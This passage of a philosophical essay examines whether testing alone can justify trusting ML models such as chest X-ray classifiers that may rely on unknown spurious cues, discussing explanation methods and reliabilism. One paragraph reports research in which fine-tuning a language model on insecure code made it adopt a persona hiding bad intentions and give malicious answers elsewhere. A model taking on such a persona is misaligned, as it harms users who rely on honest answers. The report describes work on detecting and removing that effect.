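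Such a cue is hard to find by studying the data. McCoy and colleagues could see that word overlap was a likely shortcut because thousands of training pairs supported it. A cue in only three of 50,000 images would not stand out in a count, and an automated search that keeps only patterns with a statistically reliable link to a label would probably discard it. Yang and colleagues describe a case where a single training photograph of Tony Blair had a pink background, and the model became more likely to recognise Blair in any picture with a pink background. Someone looking through the training photographs would have had little reason to suspect that background.

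### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have a related worry about theories. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, an encyclopedia article, compares it to the fact that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but cautions that scientists are rarely just fitting curves. It also presents a historical argument by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if they have thought of all the plausible ones. According to Stanford, they have repeatedly failed to do so. For instance, the evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. He concludes that today's theories probably have unconceived alternatives too.

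Testers also reason by elimination. A tester who rules out the marker, the scanner and the projection, and then concludes that a model uses the lungs, assumes that there are no other plausible cues. A study by Ben Ahmed and colleagues offers some support for Stanford's worry. They removed every cue they could think of from their COVID-19 films, but their model still ranked patients the wrong way round on films from elsewhere.

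Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that even if people often fail to notice alternatives, there may not always be more to notice. For example, someone who is bad at spotting tigers may have no tigers nearby. He also argues that Stanford's sample is biased because it contains only theories that scientists later replaced, and we would expect those to have had unnoticed rivals.

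The second objection applies to the literature on spurious cues. Researchers can publish the cues they find, but nobody can confirm that a model relies on no unknown cues, so past discoveries are a poor guide to how many models rely on such cues. Magnus (2009) defends Stanford's problem but expects it to justify doubt about only some theories. It seems right to doubt only some models, too. Chest films carry many traces of where and how a hospital took them, so an unknown cue is more likely in them than in images from a laboratory that keeps every condition the same.

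Other philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, reply to such worries that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a theory, and that a critic should produce one. This reply is weaker against testers' worries, because anyone can produce a rival to the hypothesis that a model uses the lungs, such as the hypothesis that it uses the bed rail. But a rival matters only if it is likely enough, and describing it doesn't make it likely.

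The comparison with science also fails in a way that helps the reliabilist. A hospital needs right answers but doesn't need a true theory of how the model reaches them. Bas van Fraassen similarly holds that science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, even if they are wrong about the rest. Critics answer that theories can fit all the evidence so far and still differ on observations nobody has made, as models A and B differ on films with rails. But a hospital can draw a random sample of the films it now handles and estimate an upper limit on the rate of unknown failures among them. Scientists have no comparable way to sample the observations that would decide between their theories and theories nobody has conceived.

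### Giving a probability to "something else"

A tester might try to estimate the probability that a model uses an unknown cue. Suppose she considers only two hypotheses, that the model uses the lungs or that it uses the marker, and gives each 50 per cent. She moves the marker on many films, and the model's answers never change. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities from evidence, then raises the probability that the model uses the lungs to 100 per cent, because the test has ruled out the only other hypothesis. Model B would also have passed the test, but she never gave it any probability.

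She could add a third hypothesis, "some other cue", with a probability of 20 per cent, leaving 40 per cent each for the lungs and the marker. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs to know how likely the test result would be if the third hypothesis were true. If the other cue would certainly leave the answers unchanged, the probability of the third hypothesis rises to 33 per cent. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it would, the probability stays at 20 per cent. She can't work out that chance, because "some other cue" is too vague to give a prediction, and her initial 20 per cent was also arbitrary.

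Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism as a way around this. The tester gives "something else" no definite probability and compares only the hypotheses she has listed. She can therefore conclude that the model is far more likely to use the lungs than the marker, but not that it probably uses the lungs. When somebody thinks of a new cue, the tester takes it out of "something else", gives it a probability, and checks how well the earlier results fit it. The relative probabilities of the old hypotheses stay the same.

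Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, showed that the proposal loses a classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually come to match those of the true hypothesis. They offered a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee. But a long-run guarantee would not help a hospital decide how much weight to give an unknown cue now. The rule of three does not require such a weight, because it puts an upper bound on the model's failure rate without assigning a probability to any explanation of the failures.

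### How engineers handle what remains

ISO 21448, an international standard for self-driving and driver-assistance systems, covers dangers that arise from gaps in a system's specification or performance. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. The goal is to make the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must assess the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Targeted tests correspond to the first of these tasks, and the rule of three to the second.

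Showing statistically that failures are extremely rare takes a great deal of testing. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle causes fewer than one serious accident per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without one. Developers can try to reduce the mileage by finding dangerous scenarios and fixing them one at a time, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this may be too expensive if very many rare events can trigger a failure. If there are 10,000 such events, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a fleet will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, but fixing it will lower the total risk by only a ten-thousandth.

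Developers can also offer a bounty for finding errors that the model makes with high confidence. This brings in many people's guesses instead of one team's, and somebody who has worked on a ward might think of bed rails. But people who are paid to find errors choose unusual cases on purpose, so the number they find is not an estimate of how often errors occur in use. If they find nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because nobody drew the cases at random.

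Only monitoring after release follows the mix of cases as it changes. ISO 21448 requires it, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the example of checking whether the developers' risk estimate at release was accurate. A hospital could do the same by comparing a random sample of the model's answers with later diagnoses. This could reveal errors caused by a cue nobody had thought of, but only after they had affected real patients. Small samples could also miss the problem. If a new ward raised the rate of dangerous errors from almost nothing to 1 per cent, a sample of 100 films from that ward would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The hospital would need about 300 films for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

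## Does looking inside the model remove the need for a guess?

Looking inside a model can reveal a cue that nobody had named, but a tester usually still needs a guess. The explanationist asked how the reliabilist's tester would know to visit East and not West. A tester who uses an explanation method has a similar problem, because they must decide which film to examine, which concept to test, or which of several thousand internal patterns is a bad sign.

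### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution produces heatmaps for images and similar scores for text and sound. The simplest version for images calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Concept-based explanation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept a person has specified, such as a hospital tag. The tester collects images with and without the tag and finds the direction in which the model's internal activity differs between the two sets. The tester then calculates whether moving the activity in that direction would raise the model's score for a particular answer.

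A third method ranks the training examples by their influence on one test case. For each training example, it estimates how much the model's error on that case would change if the example had counted for more or less in training. If a model relies on tags, the most influential training films for a tagged test film should have tags too.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe what each method needs from its user. The concept method tests only the concepts the user supplies. Heatmaps and rankings don't require a named concept, but they explain one case at a time. The user generally has to pick a case that contains the cue, ask about the answer the cue favours, and notice the cue in the result. A heatmap also shows which region of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that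 region matters. If a model relied on how sharply a scanner renders the lungs, its heatmap would highlight the lungs, which is the region a doctor would want it to highlight.

### A study with hidden cues

To measure how well these methods work, Adebayo and colleagues trained models with known faults. The models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In the training images, the researchers paired one answer with a signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on the signal if adding it to other images produced the paired answer more than 85 per cent of the time. To count as clean, a model had to give the paired answer less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal.

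They compared each reliant model's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the signal. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. For the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the signal was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blurred background. The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged hand X-rays to clean models, the heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the map of the tag, although the tag hardly affected those models' answers.

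When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the concept method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. They also tried anatomical concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores for these did not differ detectably between clean and reliant models, so someone who tested only anatomy would have missed the reliance. An automatic version, which cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images the researchers tried.

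Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
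|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rated the reliant models unfavorably. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know the signal. That is slightly too strong, because all three kinds of explanation lowered unwarned participants' ratings of reliant models from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. Heatmaps and concept scores did this without lowering the ratings of clean models. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still adopt a model with that rating.

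### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contained more information than these results suggested, and first criticised the measurements. Adebayo and colleagues had simulated an unsuspecting user by comparing the heatmaps of clean and reliant models on images without the signal. They took high similarity to mean that the user would notice nothing. Cardozo and colleagues calculated the same measure for artificial heatmaps on simple shapes. Ideal heatmaps, designed to expose the signal, scored 0.991 and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure could barely distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

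They proposed replacing the human user with a classifier. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy ranged from 57 to 100 per cent, depending on the dataset, signal and method, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

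In one dataset, it identified a reliant model from a heatmap at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the image contained neither the signal nor the kind of object associated with the signal. People looking at those heatmaps saw nothing obviously wrong.

So the explanations did contain evidence of the fault. But the classifier had already learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal, so the signal was unknown only to an imagined human user. A hospital could not train such a classifier for its X-ray model without first knowing which cue to put in the 70 examples. A more informative test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. Even on the original signals, the classifier may have picked up some incidental difference between the two sets of models, in which case it would have the same fault it was meant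 to detect.

### Finding cues in a model's weights

Newer methods search the whole model instead of explaining one case. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) say in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* that their method is the first that aims to find spurious correlations without domain knowledge. They train a second network to imitate part of an image model's internal computation. This network has 6,144 units for each layer, with only about 35 active at a time. Many units respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or the colour blue, and the weights between units show how strongly one concept promotes another inside the model.

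The method flags a concept as spurious for a class if the model gives it a large weight but it rarely appears with that class in a set of reference images. If a heavily weighted concept appears often, the method calls it causal. For an ImageNet model, the method flagged graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars and bird feeders as one for hummingbirds. Both findings match earlier research.

Nobody has to name graffiti to apply this rule, but graffiti must be rare in the reference images. If every film of an ill patient in the reference set had the marker on the left, the marker would have a large weight and appear often, and the method would classify it as causal. The researchers combined images from three datasets to reduce this risk. The rule can also make the opposite mistake with a genuine sign of disease that has a large weight but seldom appears.

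Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look at how a model's weights change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the training examples taught the model both to write insecure code and to adopt the persona of somebody hiding bad intentions. Their method takes the strongest pattern in the weight changes as its estimate of the unintended factor.

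They prove that this works under three assumptions. The unintended factor must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be complex, so that its own effect is spread over many directions. And the push from the unintended factor must be much stronger than the push from the task. Let s be the average strength of the unintended push, t the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task's push is spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the pattern found and the true one is then at least

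1 − 2t/(s√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the unintended push is five times as strong as the task's and r is 16, the guarantee is 0.9. If the two pushes are equally strong and r is 4, the guarantee is zero, which any pattern would satisfy.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method guarantees nothing about a factor that isn't dominant. But the calculation still returns a strongest pattern in that case, and that pattern could be the task itself. A tester can check whether the strongest pattern stands out from the next one, as it did in all three of their datasets. However, a simple task with no unintended factor might also produce a pattern that stands out. They chose datasets in which the assumptions plausibly held, and they advise users to inspect the pattern and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it.

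The researchers have good evidence that the patterns matter, because they repeated the fine-tuning while blocking changes along them. In a coding model, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.0 per cent to zero, while success at the insecure-code task fell only from 93.9 to 92.3 per cent. Another model was fine-tuned on financial posts that leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics by 13.7 percentage points, and blocking the pattern reduced the rise to 6.1 points. The researchers found the pattern without having to describe it first. But they knew which behaviour to measure, and someone who hadn't suspected a political slant would have had little reason to ask the financial model about gun control.

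### Putting names to sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, also tried to describe the cue. Their method silences or masks short pieces of a recording to find which ones affect a classifier's answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the audio that was kept. Another language model looks for descriptions that recur within a class, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

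The researchers trained classifiers to recognise five sounds from clips in which each sound occurred with a particular companion. To find out whether a classifier relied on the companion, they tested it on clips with and without that sound:

| Sound | Companion | Score with companion | Score without | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
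| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the method clearly identified it for three of them. For the fourth, it reported wind only as "continuous sound", so somebody would have had to listen to the clips to identify it. The method did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to rely on one. It also did not report any of the companion sounds for five classifiers trained without them.

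Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but they tested only six classifiers. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 39 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in six. They also counted a false alarm only when the method returned a companion they had chosen. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". They think "explosion" was a mistaken description of applause and "beep" was music cut short. They present such finds as a strength, because the method can reveal shortcuts that nobody planned. But they did not test whether the classifier relied on crowd noise, so that result could be either a false alarm or a real shortcut in a classifier they had assumed was clean.

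Existing classifiers can also supply the names. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, used 40 classifiers of facial attributes. They edited a photograph until one classifier's score fell substantially, then checked which other scores changed. Edits that made a nose look less pointy also lowered the score for smiling. The two attributes were only weakly correlated in the training labels, so a count of the training data would probably have missed this link. However, the link may come partly from the image generator, which could have changed both features together. The method can also name only cues that resemble one of the 40 attributes.

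### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler parts. It takes a list of numbers x describing the activity, converts it into a usually much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and uses z to produce a reconstruction x̂. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many of the resulting units respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about the Byzantine Empire. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that there can be more than 100,000 units, too many to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model label them.

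These tools have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the poor results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, and the better results from tasks where the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, however familiar it seems afterwards. On 113 tasks with a known concept, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's units did no better than classifiers that used the model's activity directly. But when researchers looked for what makes people click on headlines, an autoencoder gave them more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did.

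Finding a bed rail or a metal token is this kind of task. But the main study found concepts that predict people's behaviour, rather than cues that a classifier relies on. In Peng and colleagues' closest example, researchers studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, and altering the model's internal activity confirmed that it had already prepared the rhyme. So these tools can reveal an unexpected step in a model's computation. Peng and colleagues propose using them to find illegitimate features in medical models, but they don't report a case where anyone has done so.

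The candidates may also depend on the training run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If so, a tester who finds no suspicious unit might find one by retraining the autoencoder.

### Judging and confirming a discovery

None of these methods can determine by itself whether a discovered feature is spurious. Adebayo and colleagues say that this ultimately takes expertise in the subject. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a link between pointy noses and rosy cheeks was spurious because they saw no intuitive reason for it. Intuition is enough for that case, or for laughter and applause, but neither intuition nor a heatmap would help the researchers who hope to predict heart disease from normal-looking films.

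Somebody must also change the feature and check the output to confirm that the model relies on it. In two sets of film reviews, the search in *UNMASK* found word patterns that predicted whether a review was positive or negative, with an average precision above 80 per cent. The researchers could test 13 of these patterns by editing them out of the reviews. The model's probability for the associated answer fell by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the 13 edits had a statistically significant effect. The words were associated with the right answer because they expressed the reviewer's opinion, and the model's output barely changed when other words expressed it.

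A cue suggested by a heatmap or an active unit also needs this check, as the false alarms over hospital tags showed. By then the tester has at least a rough description of the cue, so the check is a targeted test. DeGrave and colleagues worked in this order with their COVID-19 X-rays, first finding possible cues and then testing them.

### The trouble with planted cues

Researchers who want to know what share of cues a method finds have the same difficulty as those who search for weak spots, and they too usually plant the cues themselves. Adebayo, Cardozo and Bolaños and their colleagues all did this. Cohen and colleagues validated their method on a classifier for smiling, to which they had added 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows. The standard tests for sparse autoencoders have the same design. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025)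 describes one in which researchers train a classifier on data with a known misleading link, such as between gender and profession, then switch off the units that seem responsible and measure how much the classifier improves.

Planted cues are probably easier to find than the cues that testers miss, because researchers have to think of a cue before planting it and tend to choose strong ones that are simple to describe. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, by contrast, most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so a heatmap had no single object to mark. The methods also did poorly on background blur, which suggests that their success with tags and stripes won't carry over to less visible cues.

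Chen and colleagues searched an ordinary ImageNet model instead of planting cues in one. But they judged their two examples partly by how well the examples matched earlier research, so the examples show that the method can find cues people had already found in another way. Editing images could still confirm a cue that nobody had found before. Enough confirmed cues of this kind would show that a method often finds unknown cues, but not how many it misses.

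The miss rate matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its model relies on a spurious cue, and it uses a method that never raises false alarms. If the method misses a quarter of such cues, finding nothing lowers the probability to 20 per cent. If it misses nine in ten of the cues that nobody has thought of, a 50 per cent probability of such a cue falls only to 47 per cent. Experiments with planted cues can support the first miss rate, but the hospital needs to know the rate for cues that nobody has thought of.

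## Does the need for a guess defeat the reliabilist reply?

The need for a guess does not defeat the reliabilist reply, but it limits what a hospital can claim to know from a good test result. The guess is usually about hospitals, patients or diseases, and seldom amounts to an account of how the model works. Here is the explanationist's objection as an argument:

1. Testing shows that a model is reliable only under the conditions that the testers tried.
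2. Choosing which conditions to try requires a hypothesis about the features the model might use.
3. Such a hypothesis is part of an explanation of why the model is right.
4. Therefore, testing alone does not justify relying on a model.

### Which conditions count as the same?

Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. No two films are exactly alike, so if test results held only for the conditions tried, a doctor could not apply them to the next patient. The premise has to let results extend to similar conditions. But East resembles North in the position of its marker and differs from it in how many patients are ill, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter.

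Popper (1962) made this point more generally in criticising Hume, who had explained expectations as habits formed by repetition. Popper replied that no event repeats another exactly, so one event repeats another only from some point of view, such as a set of expectations or interests. In one of his examples, puppies sniffed at a lighted cigarette just once, and a few days later they ran away sneezing from a rolled piece of white paper, as if it were the cigarette.

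A tester who treats two hospitals as alike also has a point of view, which partly supports the explanationist. But a point of view is much less than an explanation, since the puppies had a point of view without knowing anything about tobacco.

The reliabilist can also make the narrower claim that a model is locally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, which covers only scenarios linked to the one in question. In a 2023 article that Grote and colleagues summarise, Buijsman argues that local reliability is enough. A measure of similarity sets the range of cases, which must be wide enough to ensure that the model isn't right by accident. Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another, and gives the example of IBM's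 Watson for Oncology. It had some success in the United States, though journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgements.

A hospital that wants a model only for its own films can measure the model's accuracy on a random sample of them, and the first premise doesn't prevent this. The difficulty returns when something changes and someone has to judge whether the new films are similar enough to the old ones. Vandenburgh points out that comparing pixels won't settle this. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, many pixels change, though a doctor would think the situation almost the same. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of an ill patient's, the pixels would all match although the situations were very different. A useful measure of similarity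 therefore depends on knowing what matters in a diagnosis.

### Experiments without a theory

The philosopher Carl Hempel defended something like the second premise for science in general. According to *Main divisions of philosophy*, a set of university notes, Hempel argued that scientists need a hypothesis before they collect data, because nobody can collect all the facts and a fact is relevant only in relation to some hypothesis. Testers are in the same position. A film has a serial number, and a technician took it on a certain day of the week in certain weather, but most testers will ignore these facts.

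The hypothesis can be very weak, however. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle 1997) describes "exploratory experimentation", which is systematic but not driven by any specific theory. Scientists typically use it when they have no theory of a subject, or even no settled concepts for describing it. They might vary one condition after another to find out which ones make a difference.

Steinle later wrote a book about Ampère and Faraday, who both followed up Ørsted's 1820 discovery that electricity and magnetism interact. According to the book's publisher, the University of Pittsburgh Press, the two men developed incompatible theories, but their combined work launched a technological revolution. At least one of the theories must have been wrong in some respect, yet people could still use what the experiments had revealed.

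Much testing of models is exploratory in this sense. A tester who tries a model at ten hospitals, or blacks out one part of the film after another, has to decide what to vary but needn't guess which variation will matter. So the second premise is false about designing tests. It is more plausible about interpreting good results, since high scores at ten hospitals are good evidence that the model will do well at an eleventh only if the ten differed in the ways that matter.

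### A guess is less than an explanation

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a radiographer guesses that a model uses the marker, and the hospital moves the marker on 1,000 films. If the outputs stay the same, the hospital has more reason to rely on the model, but the guess was false, so it can't be part of the explanation of why the model is right.

The explanationist can answer that the hospital has still learned something explanatory, because it now knows that the model's success doesn't come from the marker. This is true, but it explains little of that success. Suppose there are ten features, including the marker, and the model may or may not use each one. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and ruling out the marker leaves 512. An explanation would have to identify the right combination and describe how the model gets from those features to an answer.

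The guess also doesn't have to come from studying the model. In the cases described earlier, people found useful guesses by counting patterns in training data, drawing on their knowledge of the task, or asking a language model that had never seen the tested model's answers. Sometimes an attempt to explain the model does supply the guess, and Vandenburgh recommends using heatmaps this way. If a heatmap highlights the space above a patient's shoulders, the tester can look for films that have the same space but no disease. Even then, the evidence about the model's reliability comes from its answers on those films.

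Having an explanation doesn't guarantee that anybody will think of the right test, either. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but on Ariane 5 the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. People had written this software and could read every line of it, but nobody had adequately checked whether it suited the new rocket's flight.

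### Being reliable and knowing it

Even if all three premises were true, a reliabilist who follows Goldman could deny that the conclusion follows. On this view, a reliable model can justify a doctor's belief even if nobody has shown that the model is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't describe the mental processes behind it.

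The premises then support only a weaker conclusion, that nobody can know from testing alone that a model is reliable. This still matters in practice. The same paper describes how dragonflies find water by how it polarises light. Oil polarises light more strongly, so dragonflies sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck. In a landscape without oil, the dragonfly's method is reliable even though the dragonfly can't check for oil. But a hospital choosing a model is more like someone who is deciding where to release dragonflies and needs to know whether there is any oil there.

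### Durán's indicators of reliability

Durán's account is more useful to the hospital, because it describes what evidence can show that an algorithm is reliable. Durán calls such evidence reliability indicators and divides them into three types:

- **Technical performance.** This includes accuracy, benchmarks, data from outside the training distribution, and how developers handle errors.
- **Scientific practice.** Experts choose the data and settings, and the algorithm or its outputs should connect with accepted concepts and theories.
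- **Social scrutiny.** Other researchers debate the results, test them and try to replicate them.

Durán compares trusting an algorithm to trusting a microscope. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics, and partly because trained observers can recognise what it shows and a scientific community can accept or reject their observations. On this view, hypotheses and background theory were always part of the evidence for reliability. Durán can therefore accept that testing without such knowledge is not enough. But Durán denies that justification requires tracing how the algorithm got from its input to its output.

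Durán rejected a model with an excellent score based on the indicators. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. The network had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán objects that the network was not connected to any established evidence or theory about crime.

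The verdict seems right, but the explanationist could ask what it has to do with reliability. If the network had also identified criminals correctly in photographs from many other sources, a reliabilist would find it hard to dismiss the network. A better reliabilist reason for doubt is that knowledge of crime makes such success very unlikely and suggests that the network was using some difference between the two sets of photographs. A test on new photographs could check this.

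Another of Durán's examples is a network that predicted risks for patients with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate. But its scores reflected differences in care, whereas doctors would assume that a risk score compares patients who get the same care. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, it might deprive them of the care that had kept them safe. Testing the network on more patients treated in the old way would not reveal this danger. A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could suspect it without knowing how the network worked.

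Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict. A hospital can use the indicators to decide to consult radiologists and radiographers, but not to decide whether to test the model at East or at West.

Grote and colleagues raise the possibility that computational reliabilism "presupposes what it means to provide". They worry that two of the theory's safeguards, a history of successful use and the trust of experts, work only in a field with settled standards. This concern is separate from the choice of test conditions. Machine learning often unsettles a field's standards. Legal scholars disagree, for example, about how far judges should rely on a program's estimate of someone's risk of reoffending. If experts don't yet know how to judge such a program, their trust in it is poor evidence of its reliability.

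This criticism is stronger for some uses than for others. Radiologists already know a great deal about pneumonia, and a hospital can use that knowledge without first deciding how much to trust a model's outputs. Nobody has comparable knowledge about predicting heart disease from normal-looking films, so an expert's approval of a model that does this would add little.

### Rare but serious errors

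The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single error can undermine trust in an algorithm even if the error hardly changes its average accuracy. Suppose a facial recognition system used to identify suspects has an excellent record and then picks out an innocent person. Humphreys thought that such an error could be a reason to stop regarding the system as reliable. This is a difficulty for anyone who measures reliability only by how often a system is correct.

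In reply, Durán first sets aside random faults. If the algorithm makes the same serious error in two independent runs under similar conditions, the cause is almost certainly systematic. Most mistakes by an image classifier would be systematic by this test, because it normally gives the same output each time it gets the same film. For systematic errors, Durán looks for a fault in the indicators:

| Fault in the indicator | Example | Durán's response |
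|---|---|---|
| Inadequate: it holds only under certain conditions | A face recognition system meets people in surgical masks | Suspend judgement until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system |
| Incorrect: it is the wrong evidence of reliability | The criminality network's high accuracy | Give it up once a better indicator undermines it |
| Missing: nobody included the relevant check | A system flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Rely on debate and scrutiny by the wider community |

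The first response works for masks because anyone can see them and guess that they might matter, but nothing may prompt a similar guess about a new scanner. Durán says that the problem of the missing indicator, which is essentially that of the unknown cue, involves "epistemic ignorance" and is hard to solve by technical means. Wider scrutiny brings in more people's guesses, but nobody seems to have thought of the pets until the system had wrongly flagged their owner.

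Durán admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case, and adds that rare serious errors are a problem for any theory of when to trust algorithms. This is a fair reply to the explanationist. Explanations of a model would help here only if they exposed the cues that testers had missed, and so far they have done this poorly.

### Knowledge and the right features

The explanationist may have a stronger case in asking for knowledge and not just justified belief. Vandenburgh uses a standard example in which a bus causes a crash, nobody saw which company's bus it was, and one company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Blaming that company would be right four times out of five in such cases, but a court shouldn't hold it liable on that evidence alone. Similarly, the marker model is usually right at West only because most of the patients there are ill, and its output reflects nothing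 about the particular patient.

Vandenburgh requires a belief to be safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. For a model, this means its answer must also be right in similar situations where it would give the same answer. One way to decide which situations are similar is to include any that are likely enough, given the model's answer. At West, 10 per cent of the patients whom the marker model calls ill are healthy, compared with 1.2 per cent for the lung model. If any chance of error above 5 per cent ruled out knowledge, only the lung model's diagnoses of pneumonia could count as knowledge.

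But the lung model's "no pneumonia" answers would not. Of every 100 patients at West, it correctly clears nine of the ten who are healthy and wrongly clears nine of the 90 who are ill, so half of these answers are wrong. On this reading, using the right feature is not enough for safety. A reliabilist could find all these figures by comparing answers with diagnoses, without an account of how either model works.

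Vandenburgh also gives an example in which an explanation would raise a false alarm. A model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, an explanation would reasonably list y as a factor, because y raises z from 1 to 1.3. Yet the model's answer is always correct, and changing y never alters it. What matters for safety is how the model would answer other inputs, not whether every step of its calculation uses only the right feature.

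Choosing those other inputs still takes judgement. Vandenburgh requires a model to withstand only the changes that its users expect to meet. A detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may do no harm where SARS is rare. But if SARS is common, even the detector's correct COVID-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis. To test for this, somebody has to think of SARS, which requires knowing which diseases are around but not how the detector works.

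### What does the justifying?

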